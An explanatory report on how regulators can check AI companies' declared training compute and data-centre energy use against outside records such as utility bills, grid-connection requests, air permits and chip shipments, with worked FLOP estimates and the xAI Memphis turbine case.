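# Third-party records as a check on AI compute and data-centre disclosures

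## What do AI companies and data centres disclose, and why check it against outside records?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies that run their data centres increasingly have to report how much computing they use and how much electricity it takes. Nearly all of these figures are self-reported. The utility that bills for the power, the landlord that leases the hall, the cloud company that rents out the machines and the agency that issued the permit also keep records about the same buildings for their own purposes. A regulator, auditor or treaty body (the "verifier") can compare these records with the company's declaration to see whether they are consistent.

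### The quantities involved

A data centre is one or more buildings that house computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In AI data centres, most of the calculation happens on accelerators, which are chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that carry out many simple operations at once. Developers use accelerators to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a huge amount of data. They also use them for inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests.

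Engineers count both in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real jobs run well below this peak, and the share of it they reach is called utilisation, which is commonly between a third and a half for a large training run. The compute used in a run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the seconds they ran and their utilisation.

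Electricity is measured in two units that people often confuse. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of use and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is an amount used, so a site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, a site that takes in 120 MWh delivers 100 MWh to its computers, and the rest goes mostly to cooling and electrical losses.

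### What the law requires companies to declare

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most detailed duty to declare compute. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile kind behind chatbots and agents, to keep technical documentation on each model. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the list of required contents, which includes the computational resources used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The compute figure also affects how heavy a provider's duties are, because the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 51* page explains. The Commission can change that threshold.

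Providers who want a template can use the *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice. For the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a provider reports training compute to two significant figures, the length of the run in days, chip-days by type of chip, and energy use in megawatt-hours. National authorities receive only the order of magnitude of the compute. The form has no field for where training took place. For inference, the provider reports the compute for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), but not the total volume of inference it runs.

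None of this is public by default. The AI Office has to request it, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keeping superseded versions until ten years after the model reaches the market, but only encourages them to consider publishing. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while X signed only its safety and security chapter and Meta signed none of it. The Act binds all of these companies, whether or not they signed the code.

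The AI Office has been able to request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines only since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect a week before enforcement began postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these duties, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

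The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. According to Mondaq, one batch covered safety and security, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data. Neither was about compute, so providers may not have shared their compute figures yet.

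Energy use is the least certain of the declared numbers. A provider that does not know how much energy a model used may estimate it from the compute. If it cannot do so because a compute or hardware supplier has not passed on critical information, it may enter "N/A" and name what is missing. There is also no agreed method for measuring energy use. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the standards bodies have not yet delivered the standards the European Commission requested, so the detailed requirements remain undefined. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the Commission has meanwhile run a consultation on how to measure AI's energy use, which could lead to an energy label.

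If a provider calculated its energy figure from its compute figure, the agreement between the two doesn't help verify either. The "N/A" option also allows for the possibility that a developer never held the primary record. When a developer rents its machines, the cloud company or the landlord has the meter readings, so the only measurement is an outside record.

Data-centre operators report energy and other indicators separately, under a scheme the European Commission introduced in March 2024. The energy-industry outlet Enlit describes the scheme as a first step towards a rating for data centres. The EU therefore gathers one set of figures by model and another by building, and the model form has no field linking the two. A developer may train one model in several buildings, each of which may host many models.

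In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No general federal duty to report training compute appears to have replaced it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses the same threshold to define which developers it covers, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, targets much the same companies. Both laws require safety plans and incident reports, but not compute or energy figures. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reports that a federal order of 11 December 2025 directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

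### What companies volunteer

Voluntary disclosure of energy use and emissions was declining when researchers last measured it. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share with published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% for models released in 2022, then dropped sharply. Even that share slightly overstates disclosure, since it includes figures that developers estimated from a chip's rated power rather than measured.

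Luccioni and colleagues also examined the twenty most used models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. One came with energy or emissions data, and three more came with enough detail for outsiders to make an estimate. Models with neither handled 84% of the traffic. The available figures for the energy used in pre-training (the first and usually largest phase of training) range from 0.8 MWh to 3,500 MWh, so a verifier has no typical value to use when a figure is missing.

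*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. The score fell partly because the new edition set stricter criteria for several indicators and scored some companies for the first time, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. The finding about training compute does not depend on the comparison with 2024. Companies that publish a model's weights, its trained parameters, may still not disclose the training compute, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out, with DeepSeek and Meta as examples of opaque open developers.

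### Four claims in one declaration

A statement such as "we trained this model at our Ohio campus on 10,000 H100s" combines several claims that need different evidence: that a site exists at a given place, how large it is in chips or megawatts, how much computing ran there over some period, and whether that computing was training or inference, and for which model.

Disclosures about a data centre's existence, its size, and the amount and kind of computing it does get harder to check in roughly that order. Many outsiders come across a large building with a heavy grid connection in their ordinary work. Its size depends on equipment that somebody sold, shipped and wired up. The amount of computing depends on how hard the chips worked, which outsiders can't see, and the kind of computing may leave hardly any trace outside the machines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier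 AI* lists the location of compute, its amount and its division between training and inference among the things that verifiers can check now or soon. But its methods include audits and devices inside the data centre, which give far more access than invoices do.

Even records that confirm a training run's site, chips and dates beyond doubt may not show whether it crossed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. For example, a developer might declare a 30-day run on 10,000 H100s and state that it stayed below the threshold. At full speed and 16-bit precision, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the statement is true only if utilisation was under 39%. Ordinary training runs fall on both sides of that figure. With 1,000 chips, the same records would be enough to confirm the statement, because the run would stay below the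 threshold even at full utilisation.

### Why a record made for another purpose helps

A verifier can start by checking the declared figures against one another, without involving a third party. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways to calculate training compute, one from the hardware and its running time and the other from the model's parameters. It lists agreement between such methods as one possible check.

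The sample entries printed in the EU form can be used to show how to check a filing's figures against each other, although they were not meant to describe a single training run. The sample hardware is 400,000 days of Nvidia's older A100 chip plus 200,000 H100-days, or about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at peak. The sample compute is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require 86% utilisation, about twice what good runs achieve. Compute can also be estimated with the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token of training data. The sample model has 73 billion parameters and the sample dataset has 15 trillion units. If those units are tokens, the estimate is about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the declared figure. Discrepancies like these in a real filing would justify a written query to the company.

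A company that misreports skilfully can make its figures consistent, which is a problem for the current rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on self-reported compute, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check it.

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that we would expect to see it if the claim were true but not if it were false. A self-report is weak evidence that a developer stayed under a limit, since an honest developer and a dishonest one would both report a number below it. An outside record such as an electricity bill is stronger evidence because the utility produced it to get paid, perhaps before anyone had drafted a declaration. The utility loses revenue if it records too little, and the customer complains if it records too much. To make the bill match a false declaration, the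 operator would have to tamper with the meter or involve the utility in the deception. Either would cost money and add people who might reveal it.

Outside records can contradict an operator's declaration, and they can narrow the range of false declarations that would pass, but they do not prove a declaration true. Suppose an operator declares an average draw of 60 MW and the utility billed for 20 MW. The mismatch casts doubt on the declaration without refuting it, because the site may have a second meter or its own generators, or the two figures may cover different dates. If the utility did bill for 60 MW, the declaration has passed a check it could have failed, but the bill would be the same if the power had gone to a different model, a different customer, or work unrelated to AI.

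Records corroborate each other only if they have separate origins. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that one ChatGPT request uses about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Of 100 news articles they examined, 53 repeated either the figure or the comparison. All 53 relied on one guess, based on a remark the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, made in a 2023 interview, multiplied by a figure for searches from a 2009 Google blog post. The chairman had no connection with OpenAI. The same can happen with official papers, when a permit, a tax filing and a press report all repeat what the operator put on an application form.

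Outside records also have the practical advantage of already existing. Ansari rates cloud companies' usage and billing data as deployable now, and facility power monitoring as deployable for coarse detection. Meters built into the chips would come much closer to measuring the quantity regulators care about, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

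### Declared and undeclared use

Besides testing what companies declare, a verifier may also want to look for computing that nobody declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their whole scheme on the distinction between these two tasks. The first is to check that declared uses of large-scale compute, meaning thousands of AI chips over several months, were what the developer said they were. The second is to show that no undeclared uses exist, which requires accounting for all the capacity of known data centres and establishing that nobody has a hidden one.

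At a known data centre, a verifier can compare the electricity delivered with the amount the declared jobs would use. If the utility delivered 50,000 MWh in a year and the declared jobs, with cooling and losses, account for 30,000, the operator has to explain the other 20,000. Checking a single declared run takes only the records for that run, but this comparison needs the site's complete electricity total and declarations for all the work done there, including ordinary commercial work that AI rules were not meant to cover.

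When a data centre is hidden, the verifier has no declared figure to check and must instead start from an electrical load or a shipment of chips and work out whose it is. The UN board outlines one way to reduce the problem, in which developers would notify an authority before a large training run and compute providers would confirm the notification before releasing the machines. It also concedes that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. A missing record is much less informative in a search for undeclared sites than in a check on a declared one. If an operator declares a 100 MW site that no utility has a record of, the verifier has found a discrepancy. But when no site has been declared, the lack of a utility record could mean either that there is no site or that its owner arranged the paperwork to hide it.

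## Who holds records about an AI data centre, and what does each record show?

An AI data centre needs land, a building, power, cooling, thousands of chips and the money to pay for them. Outside organisations supply, approve or finance each of these and keep records of it. The table lists the main record holders, what they typically record and how often they add new entries. The last column shows which of the four claims in a declaration the records can test: the site's existence, its size, and the amount and kind of computing done there.

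| Record holder | Main records | New entries | Claims the records can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution utility | Connection agreement, meter readings, bills | Readings every 15 to 60 minutes, bills monthly | Existence, size; amount indirectly |
| Grid operator | Connection requests and studies, load data | At each filing; load data continuously | Existence, size |
| Gas supplier | Supply contract, gas-meter readings, bills | Readings hourly or daily, bills monthly | Existence, size; amount indirectly |
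| Owner of on-site generators | Output readings, running hours, equipment leases | Continuously, invoices monthly | Existence, size; amount indirectly |
| Air-permit agency | Application, permit, compliance reports, correspondence | At application, then often every six or twelve months | Existence, size |
| Water utility | Connection, meter readings, bills | Monthly or quarterly | Existence; size only roughly |
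| Colocation landlord | Lease, power readings for each hall, access logs | Lease at signing, readings every few minutes | Existence, size; amount indirectly |
| Cloud company | Customer account, rental and usage logs | Hourly or more often | Size, amount; sometimes kind |
| Chip designer | Orders, serial numbers, warranty claims | At each order or claim | Size |
| Server builder or distributor | Orders, serial numbers, delivery addresses | At each shipment | Existence, size |
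| Customs or export agency | Import and export declarations, licences | At each border crossing or application | Size, mostly for a country or a buyer |
| Planning office | Site plans, building permits, inspection notes | At each stage of construction | Existence, size |
| Tax office | Property assessments, claims for tax relief | Yearly | Existence, size |
| Lender | Loan agreement, list of collateral, progress reports | At each instalment, then often quarterly | Existence, size |
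| Insurer | List of insured property, survey reports | Yearly, at renewal | Existence, size |

A distribution utility delivers and bills electricity, while a grid operator balances and plans the wider network. A colocation landlord rents space, power and cooling to customers who install their own computers. "Indirectly" means that the record measures energy, from which a verifier must estimate the amount of computing, with considerable error. A cloud company's usage logs come closest to showing what kind of computing was done.

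One company can hold several of these records. Google designs AI chips, installs them in its own buildings and rents them out through its own cloud, so it holds the records of the chip designer, the operator and the cloud company. For outside evidence about Google, a verifier would have to turn to the utility, the public agencies and the companies that manufacture the chips.

### Planning, tax, finance and water records

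Planning and tax offices can usually confirm that a site exists and who owns it. They are less reliable on size, because much of their paperwork describes what the applicant hopes to build. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a 2026 study of data centres with their own power plants, reports that Doña Ana County in New Mexico approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property-tax abatement for Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI. In April 2026 the developers had still not begun vertical construction. An inspector's note or a yearly assessment of installed equipment is better evidence than the original approval, though assessors often start from a list that the owner files.

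Lenders have more reason to check for themselves. A bank that finances a data centre may send an engineer to confirm progress before it releases each instalment, and if the chips are collateral it will want a list of them. An insurer may survey the building before it sets a premium. The operator's incentives also help the verifier, because a company that under-reports its chips to a regulator would have to either show its lender a longer list than the regulator received or borrow against fewer chips than it owns.

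Sometimes one holder's record narrows how another's can be interpreted. Nebius, a cloud company, agreed in September 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing from a site in Vineland, New Jersey, in nine tranches. Thomas reports that seven of them depend on a 400 MW on-site gas plant coming online in 2026, and that Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for it. If a declaration described the whole site as running that year, the verifier could ask the permit agency whether the plant was allowed to operate. If it was not, the declaration could still be true, because Nebius has also signed a deal for fuel cells that may end up at Vineland, but the company would have to explain where the power came from.

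Water bills can show that a site is running and growing. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites an Oregon city that traced nearly 30% of its water consumption to Google's data centres, whose use had tripled in five years. Inferring a site's size from its water use is much harder, because consumption depends on the cooling system and some sites have their own reservoirs. The report also gives two very different rules of thumb. The first, from the International Energy Agency, is that a 100 MW data centre directly consumes as much water as about 2,600 households. The second is seven cubic metres per megawatt-hour, or about 6 million cubic metres a year for a 100 MW site at full load. That is five or six times what 2,600 American households typically use, possibly because it includes water used at power stations. A verifier who used the wrong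 rule would misjudge the site's size by the same factor.

### What a grid-connection request shows

A developer who wants power from the grid must request it, often years before the site opens, so the request is one of the earliest outside records of a planned data centre. It gives a location, a maximum load in megawatts and a start date. The utility or grid operator then studies whether the network can carry the load. The request is still the developer's own statement, and it is a poor guide to how much power the site will use.

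Texas has the most extreme figures. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that requests from large users had reached 438 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) by June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centres. The highest demand the Texas grid has met is about 85.5 GW. *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) explains that a company could join the queue by filling out an information form. In March, the queue stood at 233 GW and only about 7.5 GW had connected, according to *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* (BIC Magazine).

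Much of the excess in requests to utilities comes from projects that nobody will build or that are counted more than once. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* describes developers filing the same project with several utilities because they do not know which can serve them fastest. Speculators also claim places in the queue without having land or a customer. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 1,066 GW of data-centre requests across the United States and expects utilities to commit to about 28% of that.

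Requests for grid power shrink when they cost money. After Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began requiring developers to sign contracts with credit obligations and shortfall payments, the data-centre load it rated as highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW. Texas now requires large customers to pay a $100,000 fee and disclose duplicate requests. The state's first combined study of requests, "Batch Zero", is for projects that already have financing and land. A request made under these rules is better evidence of a real project than one made before them, so a verifier needs to know when the developer filed it.

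Even the sites that developers do build use less power than they requested. ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) explains how the Texas grid operator corrects for this. The operator counts new data-centre demand at 49.8% of the requested amount, based on experience with data centres due to open in 2022–2024. New large loads of all kinds due in those years started about 220 days late on average. If a request rests on an officer's letter and not a signed contract, the operator also multiplies it by 55.4%, based on the record of such loads. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update June 2025 RPG* (2025) gives the example of a 100 MW data centre backed only by a letter, which counts as 27.6 MW (100 × 55.4% × 49.8%).

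Part of the explanation is that operators ask for a connection large enough to run all the computers and cooling at once, with a margin for faults and maintenance. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a national study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put the average use of connection capacity at around 50%, but warn that this figure is not well documented. The figure is similar to ERCOT's factor, but Berkeley Lab compares average draw over a year with connection capacity, while ERCOT uses its factor to adjust a forecast of peak demand.

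Once the site is connected, its agreed capacity limits how much electricity it can draw through that connection. A 60 MW connection can deliver at most 525,600 MWh in a year (60 MW × 8,760 hours). If an operator declared 700,000 MWh of grid electricity at that site, either the declaration would be wrong or the site would have another connection. A verifier can learn little from the agreement about consumption below the limit, since average draws of 20 MW and 50 MW are both consistent with it.

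Grid operators also keep measured data but publish only aggregates. ERCOT's *March TAC Report* (2026) describes two monthly totals for the large loads it has approved. One adds up each site's own highest draw in the month, and ERCOT uses it to judge how much approved load is now operating. The other is the highest combined draw at any moment, which was 3,801 MW in March 2025. In one published breakdown, ERCOT merges categories with fewer than five customers to protect their data, so an outsider could not use that breakdown to isolate a site. PJM, the largest US grid operator, has proposed a registry of individual loads, which is closer to what a verifier would want. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM asked the federal energy regulator in November 2026 to approve the registry, which would cover every load of 50 MW or more at a single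 location and include a baseline for its current service.

### Power generated on site

Some data centres generate most or all of their power on site, usually from natural gas, and that power may never pass through the utility's meter. Developers choose this mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which Thomas reports can take up to seven years in Virginia's main data-centre cluster.

Estimates of how far the practice will spread vary widely. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports about 114 GW planned worldwide as of March 2026, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States. Thomas found about 90 GW across 59 US data centres, more than a quarter of planned US data-centre capacity. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) reports that Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power projects, had counted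 189 GW in the United States alone by mid-2026, roughly double its figure for the end of 2025. The person who compiled that count said it was nearly impossible to tell which proposals had a real chance.

The estimates of capacity already running are much closer together. BloombergNEF and Thomas both put it at about 2 GW, and Thomas attributes 1,498 MW of that to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Smith and colleagues' estimate for US data centres in 2024 implies an average draw of about 22 GW, so utilities still hold the main energy records for most of the sector. That will change if developers build even a quarter of what they have announced, and the sites affected would include some of the largest.

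At a site that generates its own power from gas, a verifier can use the gas supplier's meter readings to estimate how much electricity the site generates. Smaller gas turbines typically turn 30% to 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so a bill for 10,000 MWh of gas implies 3,000 to 4,000 MWh of electricity. The verifier can narrow that range by finding out which turbines the site has. Air permits often list the turbines' models and capacities, and Thomas notes that press releases leave these details out.

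The generator's output readings would be more precise, but they are outside evidence only if an outside company owns the plant. Williams, a gas-pipeline company, is building plants for Meta in Ohio, one of them under a ten-year energy service agreement. It would normally have to keep its own record of what it supplied. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, owns xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, so the nearest outside company with a meter there is the fuel supplier.

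Sites can also switch power sources. Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas, is due to run off-grid for five years on a 366 MW gas facility, which the local utility may then connect to its network. A verifier who checked only the utility's records would find no generation for those years, then a large plant that seemed to appear suddenly. Batteries make hourly records harder to interpret because the site can use energy later than the turbines produce it, but over a month they change the total only by the energy they lose.

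Local law determines how much of this information becomes public. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site power plants. The process requires no public notice, hearing or consultation with local officials. The agency that approves the plant still has the application, so a regulator with legal access to it would lose less information than a journalist or a neighbour would.

### The Memphis turbines

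xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, announced its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024 and soon began to install gas turbines there. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a dated account of what followed. SELC is the Southern Environmental Law Center, which has represented community groups against the company, so this is one side's chronology. In August 2024 it asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits for the site, and the department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

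On 9 April 2025 SELC had the site photographed from the air and counted 35 turbines. Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. Ordinary photographs could not refute this, because idle and running turbines look much alike from above. SELC therefore commissioned thermal images, which it dates to 24 April, and these showed more than 30 turbines running.

The images are strong evidence against the mayor's figure. A turbine that had just shut down might still look hot, but that could explain only one or two of the 15 extra turbines. The images cover only a moment and do not show how much power each turbine was producing, so they cannot give the site's load in megawatts. The permit application also gave 15, but it lends the mayor's number little support. SELC describes the mayor as speaking for xAI, in which case both figures probably came from the company. The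 gas supplier could have tested the claim from its meter readings, because 30 turbines burn roughly twice as much fuel as 15 of the same size at the same output.

In June 2025 SELC gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Thermal imaging on 1 July showed 24 turbines still on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The county issued a permit for 15 the next day. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* gives a final tally of up to 35 turbines run, 20 removed and 15 permitted. The local air board dismissed SELC's appeal against the permit as moot in December 2025.

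The permit created the kind of record that had been missing. According to Particle.news' summary, *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site*, it covers 15 Solar SMT-130 turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW. Thomas lists that model at 16.5 MW, so 15 turbines would supply 247.5 MW, which agrees with the stated total. The company must report twice a year, keep monitoring records for five years and stay within a cap on start-ups and shutdowns. A verifier could compare these records with a declared load, though the company compiles them and they cover only the permitted turbines.

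The same dispute then moved across the state line to Southaven, where a plant largely powers xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that it needed no air permits for the plant's turbines, which sit on trailers, because they were "temporary" and "mobile". Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that such turbines can operate for up to 12 months, and that the department later gave some of them five more months.

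Reporters had no permits to consult, so they used the regulator's correspondence. Emails between the state and xAI's consultants showed that the company had installed 59 unpermitted turbines for Colossus 2, 57 of them in Southaven, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (July 2026). The company had publicly acknowledged 27, but that figure was for January. xAI was adding turbines through the spring, so the gap does not prove that the earlier number was false when the company gave it. By October the lawsuit concerned 69 turbines. A verifier comparing two counts of a fast-growing site has to make sure that they refer to the same week.

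The state approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026. In July the company said it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted ones (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). On 30 October a federal judge rejected the argument that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources and let the NAACP's lawsuit proceed (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). The court had not yet ruled on the request for an injunction to stop the turbines.

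At both sites, the lack of a permit reflected how a regulator read the law, not whether turbines were there. A verifier who finds no permit should therefore ask for the agency's emails and exemption decisions before concluding that the site has no generators. Aerial images can fill the gap for a time, but Baker and colleagues count satellite images and open-source information among the less robust supplements to a verification system. The Memphis flights fit that description, as they worked because someone already knew where to look and had a specific claim to test.

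### From equipment shipments to energy use

The companies that supply the computers hold sales records, which are separate from energy bills. A chip designer such as Nvidia sells mainly to server builders, who sell complete machines to operators or through distributors. The designer knows how many chips it sold, and the builder or distributor usually knows where the machines went. A distributor may also have run know-your-customer checks, which establish who the buyer is and sometimes what the purchase is for. Customs agencies hold a declaration for each border crossing, and an application for an export licence normally names the intended user. All of these records become less useful if the buyer later resells or moves the equipment.

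Custom chips are harder to track through third-party records. Smith and colleagues estimate that just over seven million accelerators were shipped in 2024, and that 27% of them were built for specific purposes, mostly designed by Google, Meta and Amazon for their own data centres. The companies that manufacture such chips usually report the revenue as one total without naming customers, and the companies that deploy them rarely disclose how many they have.

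Berkeley Lab uses shipment data to estimate the electricity use of all US data centres, without relying on operators' declarations. The researchers start with market-research figures for the servers and accelerators shipped each year. They assign the accelerators to servers and assume that an AI server with accelerators stays in service for five years, which gives 4.2 million such servers in operation in 2024. They estimate each server type's average power draw and multiply it by the number installed. They then add storage and networking equipment, and multiply the total by power usage effectiveness (PUE) to include cooling and electrical losses. This gives 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or millions of megawatt-hours) for 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity consumption. The central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, within a range of 521 to 843.

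The average power draw is the hardest step, because a server uses much less power when it is idle. Berkeley Lab calculates it as

average power = (operating power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation)).

Utilisation here means how busy a server is over a year, not the share of peak FLOP that a job achieves. The laboratory assumes 80% for training servers. For inference servers it assumes 20% by 2030, because operators install enough machines for the busiest hours. It sets idle power at 20% of a server's rated maximum, but some industry experts suggested it could reach 50%. Raising both idle power and inference utilisation to 30% adds about a fifth to the 2030 estimate.

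The shipment figures are themselves estimates. Analysts often estimate the number of chips by dividing forecast revenue by an assumed average price, then check the result against data from server makers and component suppliers. The firm that supplies the main accelerator data updates it about every six months, and recent updates have cut expected shipments for 2030 by as much as half. The firm also assigns all custom chips worldwide to the United States, though Google runs some of its own abroad. The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and estimated about 430 TWh for 2030, a third below Berkeley Lab's figure, largely because it assumed different shipments. With errors this large, national shipment data could reveal that operators' declarations together omit a large part of the country's computing, but could not reveal that one site is missing.

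A verifier with one site's delivery records can apply the same steps to that building without relying on market estimates. Suppose the records show 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each, and that each server is rated at 10 kilowatts and draws 8 when working and 2 when idle. With a PUE of 1.145, Berkeley Lab's average for AI facilities in 2024, the servers would use about 85,000 MWh a year at the training level of activity and 40,000 MWh at the inference level. Even at full rated power all year, they would use at most about 125,000 MWh. If the site's electricity bills showed 200,000 MWh for the year, the site would have to contain equipment missing from the delivery records, or cooling far less efficient than the average.

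## How much can electricity records say about the amount of computing?

A verifier with delivery records can predict how much energy a site should use. With an electricity bill, the verifier can instead try to work out how much computing the energy could have powered. The calculation is short, but it needs five numbers and the utility holds only one of them.

### From megawatt-hours to FLOP

The conversion is

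compute = metered energy ÷ PUE ÷ power per accelerator × peak speed × utilisation.

Dividing the metered energy by PUE gives the energy that reached the computing equipment. Dividing that by the average power of one accelerator, including its share of the rest of the server, gives accelerator-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). Multiplying accelerator-hours by peak speed, with hours converted to seconds, gives the most computing those chips could have done. Multiplying that maximum by utilisation gives an estimate of the computing they actually did.

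The steps from accelerator-hours onwards are the standard hardware-based calculation of training compute, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also set out for providers. A verifier with only an electricity bill has to infer the chips and hours that a provider can look up.

Suppose a utility billed a data centre for 7,200 MWh over 30 days. That is 720 hours, so the site drew 10 MW on average. An H100 uses roughly 1 kW, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 10 MW would run about 10,000 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the same rule of thumb. PUE drops out as a separate step here because the 1 kW already covers cooling. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the ceiling is

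10,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 40% utilisation, the estimate is about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the EU's threshold. This assumes that the bill covers all the site's power, including any generated on site, and that all of it went to H100s working on one model.

### How far the inputs can move the answer

When the chip type and number format are known, utilisation is the largest source of error. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language-model training, so the estimate ranges from 0.5 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For all types of AI work, Baker and colleagues give a utilisation range from below 1% to around 90%.

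Energy use falls more slowly than computing activity, so a monthly electricity bill may understate a drop in computing. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a life-cycle study of a model called Moshi, found that lowering the assumed average activity of the chips from 95% to 50% cut the estimated primary energy by only 27%. A verifier who assumed that energy and computing rise and fall in proportion would overestimate the work done in a slack period.

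The power drawn by each accelerator is better known, at least for the H100. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines measurements from a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data. Even the heaviest training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the server's 10.2 kW rating, or about 0.97 kW per accelerator. The 1 kW in the worked example therefore leaves almost nothing for cooling outside the server and is a little too low.

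The rounded figure put the site just above the threshold, but using 0.97 kW and a separate PUE puts it below for each of three PUE values. At a PUE of 1.10, which the Moshi study uses for an efficient data centre, the estimate at 40% utilisation is 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP. At 1.40, the study's value for a less efficient one, the estimate is 0.76 × 10^25. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, fits a mean PUE of 1.49 to an EU survey of data centres, which would give 0.72 × 10^25.

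A verifier who divides electricity use by manufacturers' power ratings underestimates the number of chips, and therefore the amount of computing, because chips typically draw 60% to 80% of their rating. Using the H100 server's 10.2 kW rating instead of the measured maximum would miss about a quarter of the accelerator-hours. *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint of open-source AI, makes the reverse calculation, multiplying chip-hours by rated power to estimate a model's energy use, so its result is an upper bound. Newkirk and colleagues found that methods based on rated power misjudged actual draw by 27% to 37%. Their own model was off by 11.4%, but it requires the number of operations as an input, which is what the verifier is trying to find.

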